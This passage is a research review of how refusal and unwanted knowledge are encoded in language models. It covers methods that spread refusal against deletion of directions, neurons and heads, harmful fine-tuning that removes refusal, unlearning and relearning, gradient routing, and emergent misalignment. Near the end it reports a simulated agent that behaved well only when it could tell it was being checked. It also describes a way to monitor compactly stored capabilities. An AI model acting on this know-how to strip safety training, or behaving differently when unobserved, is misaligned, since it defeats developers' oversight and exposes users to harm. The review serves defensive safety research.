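The protection may not come from disabling neurons alone. When Gao and colleagues disabled neurons but left out the KL term, deletion succeeded 78% of the time, slightly more often than after plain refusal training. With all four losses but no correction for conflicting gradients, it succeeded 80% of the time, and sentiment accuracy fell to 59%, not far above guessing. The protection appeared only when all the parts were used together, which makes it hard to separate the effect of spreading refusal from the effect of more stable training.

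Huang and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the same 256 harmful requests without dropout, so some or all of their improvement could come from the extra refusal examples. However, their model lost refusal more slowly as heads were removed, which suggests that dropout also changed the encoding.

### Which kinds of damage the studies tested

The table lists the damage that each method faced in the published comparisons.

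| Method | Jailbreak prompts | Deletion of parts | Later fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-closed alignment | Yes | Directions and neurons | No |
| DeepRefusal, in Coalson and Hong's tests | Yes | Directions | No |
| Attention-head dropout | Yes | Attention heads | No |
| Distributed safety alignment | Direct harmful requests only | Neurons, weights and a direction | None in the main text |
| NeuronGuard | Yes | Neurons | Only with its safety losses active |
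| SafeNeuron, in later comparisons | Yes | Neurons, weights and a direction | Unclear |

The entry for SafeNeuron is unclear because Gao and colleagues do not state whether they applied the method before or after training on the new task. NeuronGuard involves fine-tuning on a new task, but its safety losses contribute to every update. Its experiments therefore show that a developer can maintain refusal during fine-tuning, but they do not test whether refusal survives once the safety losses stop. Customers who download a model's weights can leave those losses out. The LoX experiments, which strengthened refusal without spreading it, did include later fine-tuning on harmless and harmful data.

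The closest evidence on survival comes from an appendix to the fail-closed study. Coalson and Hong tested whether the directions they had found in successive rounds still worked in the finished models. In each of three models, four to six of the ten directions still made the model refuse more than 20% of harmless requests when added to its activations. The earlier of these had lasted through several rounds of further training.

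Those rounds were less likely than most fine-tuning to weaken the old directions. The loss on harmful requests was computed after the projection had removed those directions, so its gradient had no component along them. Training on harmful requests therefore could not directly weaken the signal in those directions, though changes elsewhere could affect it. The learning rate was also at most a tenth of the one that destroyed refusal in the Llama and Qwen fine-tuning experiments, and no training step rewarded compliance with a harmful request. A customer's fine-tuning might differ in all of these respects.

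### Would the pathways fail together?

In the ten-pathway example, backups almost eliminated the risk only if they failed independently. Gao and colleagues assume independence in a proof that their method lowers an upper bound on attack success. They suppose that an attacker can exploit each of s safety neurons with probability α, and that exploiting one is enough:

chance of success = 1 − (1 − α)ˢ

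With α at 0.1 and ten neurons, the chance is 65%. The proof assumes the attacker cannot affect neurons that were disabled in training, so disabling five of the ten lowers the chance to 41%. But the finished model uses all its neurons. If training had spread refusal over 20 neurons, the same formula would give 88%. The formula assumes that refusal fails if any one neuron fails, so it does not explain why redundancy would help.

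Whether refusal pathways fail together under harmful fine-tuning probably depends on when they are active. If all of them contribute to every refusal, as the five active directions in the fail-closed Llama-3 model seem to, each training step weakens them all. A backup that stays inactive until the main pathway fails would receive little or no gradient at first, so training would have to disable the pathways one after another.

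Even if training gave refusal silent backups, they might add only modest protection against an attacker. Qi and colleagues' harmful fine-tuning raised attack success above 87% in six steps. If ten equally strong pathways had to fail in turn, the same attack might take about sixty steps, which is still a short training run. Silent backups could be more useful against harmless fine-tuning, which is not aimed at refusal and may stop before it affects them.

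Harmless fine-tuning can teach a model to begin with an answer, and this habit can undermine refusal however many internal pathways recognise the request as harmful. The tests with forced compliant openings roughly approximate this damage. They suggest that the spread-out refusal of the fail-closed Llama-3 model could still collapse, while the Gemma and Qwen models might recover after a compliant opening. However, forcing an opening leaves the weights unchanged, while fine-tuning may also damage the pathways that would allow recovery.

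In *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) take the opposite approach. They try to keep safety neurons separate from those used for general abilities, so that later fine-tuning on a new task is less likely to change them. This could protect refusal from harmless training, but it would also leave a compact target for deletion. In Xie and colleagues' tests, a related method that trains only the safety neurons gave almost no protection against deletion, which succeeded on 273 of 313 requests in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 279 for the original model.

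### Starting earlier

All the spreading methods described here modify a model that already refuses. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026), which presents another such method, leaves open whether the main stage of preference training could make refusal less sparse from the start.

Developers could start even earlier, during pretraining, when the network learns most of its other abilities. Of the models Sam and colleagues trained, those given safety material from the 20% point onwards were the safest after fine-tuning on mathematics. The spreading methods have not been tested this way. But early safety training doesn't disable any components, so it doesn't specifically encourage the model to build backups. It might instead strengthen refusal or tie it more closely to the model's general representation of harm. Researchers could test whether it also spreads refusal by deleting increasing numbers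 of heads or neurons from those models and from versions that learned to refuse later.

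## Removing unwanted knowledge and behaviour

If compact encodings are fragile, a compactly stored feature should be easy to remove and should stay removed. Experiments support the first prediction much better than the second. Deleting a small part of a network can remove knowledge, but further training often restores it from what the remaining weights still hold. Removal lasts longest when the rest of the network never learned the unwanted material.

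### Concepts that come back

Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, fine-tuned three small language models to find the names of people, places and organisations in text. They ranked each model's neurons by how differently they responded to place names, deleted the top half, and retrained each model on the same task. In DistilBERT, which has 66 million weights, the deletion reduced the F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) from 0.937 to 0.034. Two passes through the training data raised it to 0.915.

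After retraining, the surviving neurons had taken over the role of the removed ones. Neurons that responded to place names had been most common in DistilBERT's last layer, but after retraining they were most common two layers earlier. Many of them had previously responded to something related. For example, one neuron that originally responded to "Bronze" and "Egyptian" came to respond to "Maltese" and "Malaysian" as well.

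This is weaker evidence about compact encodings than it appears, because half of a network's neurons is a large part of it. The original fine-tuning took only three passes through the data, so recovery in two doesn't show that the damaged model had much of a head start. The ranking was also unreliable, since the neurons most tuned to place names were evidently not the ones the task depended on most. In DistilGPT2, another of the models, deleting the top-ranked half lowered the F1 score only from 0.434 to 0.385, whereas deleting a random half lowered it from 0.443 to 0.219.

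A newer experiment, reported in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, damaged a known mechanism by training instead of deletion. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) used GPT-2-small, which can complete "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with "Rebecca". Earlier researchers had traced this ability to a small group of attention heads, some of which copy the right name to the output. Other heads act as backups, copying the name if the main ones are switched off.

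Chhabra and co-authors trained the model on sentences that ended with a wrong name. The damage was concentrated in the heads that already performed the task, and the main copying heads stopped copying the right name. With further training, the model completely lost the ability to do the task, despite having backup heads. One would expect this if training against a behaviour weakens all its pathways together. Retraining on correct sentences restored the original mechanism within a few passes through the data.

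Forgetting through ordinary training can leave traces too. *Lost but not erased* (2026) describes speech models that learned German for 8,400 updates and then switched abruptly to French. These models later relearned German faster than models that had started with English learned it. The advantage disappeared when the researchers cut out the earliest layers, which suggests that those layers had kept some of the sounds of German.

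### Confining knowledge from the start

Finding a concept in a finished network is difficult, so some researchers decide in advance where the network will store it. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues did this by controlling which parts of the network learn from which examples. Every part still contributes to the output, but on chosen examples a mask blocks weight updates outside a chosen region. To remove a topic, they used three steps:

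1. Add extra neurons to some of the layers.
2. Train the network from scratch. On selected tokens in the unwanted text, reduce or reverse learning in the original neurons of those layers, so that the extra neurons learn the topic.
3. Delete the extra neurons, then train briefly on other text to repair the side effects.

They tested this on a model with 28 million weights trained on children's stories, treating any story about forests, trees or woodland as unwanted. After the deletion, they retrained the model on 64 of those stories. When every unwanted story was labelled, the model that best resisted retraining was one that had never seen any of them. After the researchers allowed for gradient routing's lower general ability, it did no better than RMU, which fine-tunes a finished model to scramble its activations on unwanted text.

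When some unwanted stories were unlabelled, gradient routing beat even data filtering, which removes only the labelled stories. Cloud and colleagues attribute this to absorption. Once the extra neurons have learned about forests from labelled stories, they also improve predictions on unlabelled ones, which leaves less for the other neurons to learn.

The results were less clear in a larger model, with 700 million weights. The researchers confined learning on 20 virology-related tokens to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology text and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deletion damaged the whole model. After 32 training steps on ordinary text and 20 on two virology documents, the loss was still 0.18 higher than before the deletion on virology text and 0.03 higher on ordinary text. Retraining had undone about nine tenths of the increase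 on virology text.

A refined version, selective gradient masking, held up better. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 254 million weights on Wikipedia and reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology. Biology articles updated only these components. On a tenth of the other articles, they switched the reserved components off, so the rest of the network learned to work without them. The remaining articles trained the whole network as usual. After training, they set the reserved components to zero.

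They then measured how much retraining each model needed to predict biology text as well as a model that had trained on everything.

| How the researchers removed biology | Retraining steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Leaving out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Leaving out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment articles | 350 | 92 million |
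| Selective gradient masking, then deletion | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million biology tokens. The model treated with gradient masking needed about two thirds of that amount to recover, and the RMU model needed only a tenth. Part of the difference may reflect general ability, since gradient masking left the model slightly worse at predicting other text. When Shilov and colleagues compared the gradient-masked model with a filtered model of equal general ability, the two relearned biology at about the same rate in the later stages.

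The filtered models had no compact store of biology to delete, yet they were about as hard to retrain. So compactness let the researchers remove biology without removing much else, but the removal lasted because the other weights had learned little biology. The researchers measured how much the other weights learn in a smaller model trained on English and Spanish stories. With 144 million Spanish tokens left unlabelled, the model after deletion had learned about as much Spanish as one trained normally on 965,000 tokens, less than 1% as many.

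Confining knowledge to removable parts of a model is much harder once the model has learned it. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tries to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts in a trained mixture-of-experts model, which routes each token through only a few of its many subnetworks, or experts. When the researchers used only update masking, the model still scored 68.4% on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, after they deleted the removable experts. The mask had kept new material out of the original experts but had not removed the hazardous knowledge already in them. Even with two additional mechanisms, a separate cleanup step still had to lower the score by 30.5 to 36.6 points after deletion.

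### Unlearning in a finished model

Developers who discover a problem after training usually rely on unlearning, which adjusts the weights until the model stops producing the unwanted material. Further training often reverses this. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) reports that 200 steps of fine-tuning restored nearly all of a model's performance on hazardous biology questions, and that none of the tested methods prevented this. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) finds that even harmless fine-tuning data can bring back removed content.

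One possible reason is that unlearning changes the wrong weights. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LACUNA* by planting facts about invented people in known weights. They divided the people into six groups and, for each group, let training on its facts update only a random 5% of the weights in most layers. Then they applied three existing unlearning methods to three of the groups and checked which weights had changed.

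The measure is the chance that a weight storing the facts gets a higher change score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. When three methods removed email addresses from a model with a billion weights, the most precise, SimNPO, reached only 0.515. A simple method that was told which weights to change reached 0.915.

The researchers then fine-tuned the models on facts about other invented people and asked 200 times for each removed email address. The method with the right locations leaked the fewest addresses, but for phone numbers and driver's licence numbers it was no more resistant than SimNPO. Location seems to affect how well removal survives fine-tuning, but it isn't the only factor.

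These facts were compact only relative to the size of the model. They took up 5% of the weights, which is still a great many in a large model, and those weights were scattered over nearly all the layers. The favoured method succeeded because it used the locations of those weights, not because there were few of them.

Unlearning is also a learned change, and further training can overwrite it like any other. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that unlearning in a Llama model with eight billion weights changed activations mostly along a few dominant directions, those in which activations vary most. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change along these directions, but much less of the change along minor ones.

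Their simplified theory predicts that T steps of retraining recover the following share of the change in a direction:

recovered share ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction and 0.001 for a minor one, 30 steps recover 95% of the change along the dominant direction and 3% along the minor one.

Xiao and colleagues therefore designed an unlearning loss that ignores the dominant directions. They combined it with an earlier method, CIR, which removes dominant directions from the gradients. To test this, they made a model unlearn a set of facts, retrained it on 80% of them and asked it about the rest. They chose the two parts to share as little information as possible, so any answers the model recovered probably came from knowledge that unlearning had left in the weights. The table shows accuracy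 on multiple-choice questions about hazardous cybersecurity, on which the original model scored 57.6%.

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Basic method, new loss | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Basic method, CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Basic method, CIR and new loss | 25.9% | 31.6% |

The new loss helped only a little by itself but made a clear difference when combined with CIR. Excluding the same number of random directions instead gave 37.6% after retraining, no better than CIR alone. In the formula, recovery depends on the variance along a direction and not on the number of directions, so these results may not show that changes spread over many directions last longer. Retraining reverses the dominant changes because the retraining data vary along the same directions, so a change in one minor direction should last as well as a change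 in many.

*Spectral Unlearning* (2026) also found that updates that treated each weight matrix as a whole made removed text harder to recover than updates calculated weight by weight.

### When training discards the spare copies

A network may also make a feature more compact without being required to. Ye and Cui (2026), in *Efficient Representations are Controllable Representations*, reserved 16 of the 3,072 dimensions in a model's activations as flags for five topics: dogs, cats, animals, food and programming. They first set the flags to the right values during training so the model could learn to use them. Then they stopped setting the flags and trained the model to set them itself.

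The flags controlled what the model wrote, even though it could have kept using only its other 3,056 dimensions. With the flags for dogs, animals and programming switched on, the model responded to a request for a funny story with one about a dog learning to code.

The topics also became harder to detect elsewhere. Before this training, simple classifiers using all 3,072 dimensions of one layer detected the topics with an average accuracy of 82.3%. Afterwards, classifiers using only the other 3,056 dimensions reached 71.9%. Among the flagged topics, accuracy fell most for cats, by 18 points, and least for programming, by 4. For finance, which had no flag, it fell only from 87.0% to 85.4%.

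Ye and Cui argue that dimensions are scarce, so a model that can read a feature from one reliable place gains by using the other dimensions for something else. Reserving more dimensions did make the model worse at predicting ordinary text. If they are right, the backup pathways created by methods that spread refusal might fade once training no longer rewards them. But the evidence comes from one model, and the experiments included no later training.

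Much of the topic information also stayed outside the flags, so deleting the flags would probably not erase a topic. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025), which describes a similar way to assign concepts to chosen dimensions, predicts that deletion will leave detectable traces in the other dimensions.

### Misbehaviour learned through a small update

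Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that a model learns from narrow harmful training. In the original experiments, models trained to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers were misogynistic or expressed a wish to destroy humanity.

The update that causes emergent misalignment can be extremely compact. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that produced it with a single rank-1 LoRA update. Other researchers extracted a misalignment direction from the activations of a model trained this way. They could steer the original model with the direction, and they also removed it from two other misaligned models.

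Low-rank training may even make the misbehaviour more likely to spread. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on insecure code. After rank-32 LoRA, 3.4% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. They suggest that a low-rank update strengthens a misaligned persona the model already represents because this is easier than learning insecure coding separately, whereas full fine-tuning is flexible enough to change only how the model codes.

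Low rank isn't necessary for misalignment, though, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 19% of answers misaligned. The persona direction was also an unreliable target. Removing it from one misaligned model cut the rate from 21% to 10%, but steering the model away from it during full fine-tuning on the medical advice raised the rate from about 19% to 28%. The model had evidently learned the same behaviour in another way.

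Rao and colleagues came closest to testing whether compactly learned misbehaviour is easier to train away. They trained a 14-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They did this once with a single rank-1 adapter, the small set of extra weights that LoRA trains, and once with rank-32 adapters throughout the network. Both models became aligned again within about 40 safe examples and seemed to stay aligned when training on risky advice resumed.

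This apparent permanence was largely an artefact of the safe answers being much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched their lengths, a second round of risky advice could make the model misaligned again. Rao and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent speed of realignment also disappeared. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that the rank-1 misbehaviour was easier to remove. The comparison is also confounded, because the two settings also differed in learning rate, scaling and the number of matrices they changed.

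Correction seems to transfer widely. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) misaligned models on one of twelve kinds of data, such as medical advice or summaries of financial texts. They then fine-tuned each model on good examples of each kind. Most of these datasets reduced emergent misalignment to nearly zero, even when the good examples involved a different task from the harmful ones. But a low rate after realignment doesn't show that the misbehaviour is gone for good. It may return, just as a model that has stopped refusing can start again after training on a few safety examples.

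### Durable or correctable

Making a trait harder to overwrite also makes it harder to correct if it turns out to be a mistake. In the example used to explain LoX, one round of training stops a model refusing if its refusal score starts at 1, but a model that starts at 2.25 needs three rounds. This helps protect useful refusals when a customer's training happens to weaken them, but it also triples the training needed to correct a mistaken refusal, such as declining questions about a harmless medicine.

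Xiao and colleagues warn that someone could also use persistent unlearning to remove safety behaviours, which developers would then have trouble restoring.

Knowing where a behaviour is located in a network may ease the trade-off, because a developer can switch off that component without retraining the whole network. Cloud and colleagues showed this with a simulated agent that could reach either a diamond, the intended goal, or a ghost. The researchers could check which one it reached only some of the time, and the agent could tell when. Ordinary training taught it to avoid the ghost when they could check and to seek it out if it was nearby when they couldn't. Gradient routing put diamond-seeking and ghost-seeking into separate modules, so the researchers could use the diamond module alone. With checks available 5% of the time, this worked about as well as the other methods did with six times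 as much checking.

A developer might keep the component's location secret so that outsiders couldn't delete it. A classifier did little better than chance at identifying the weights in which Boglioni and colleagues had planted facts. But further training can weaken a behaviour even if nobody knows where it is stored, so secrecy offers little protection against it. Sparse memory fine-tuning also limits learning to chosen places, so in principle it could leave a record of where to look for a mistake.

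Compact encodings are also easier to monitor. Cloud and colleagues confined the token "California" to one entry in a language model's activations. Related tokens such as "Oregon" and "Colorado" became associated with the same entry. Adding a number to that entry steered the model towards writing about California. They suggest that a monitor could watch a module of this kind and restrict access when a dangerous capability becomes active.

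Such a monitor would miss the capability if the model could use it in another way, and the experiments on reserved dimensions and medical advice suggest that this is a real risk. However, spreading a feature over more neurons does not necessarily make it harder to monitor. In Xie and colleagues' Qwen model, a single direction still controlled refusal, and a monitor could read that direction as easily as an attacker could remove it.
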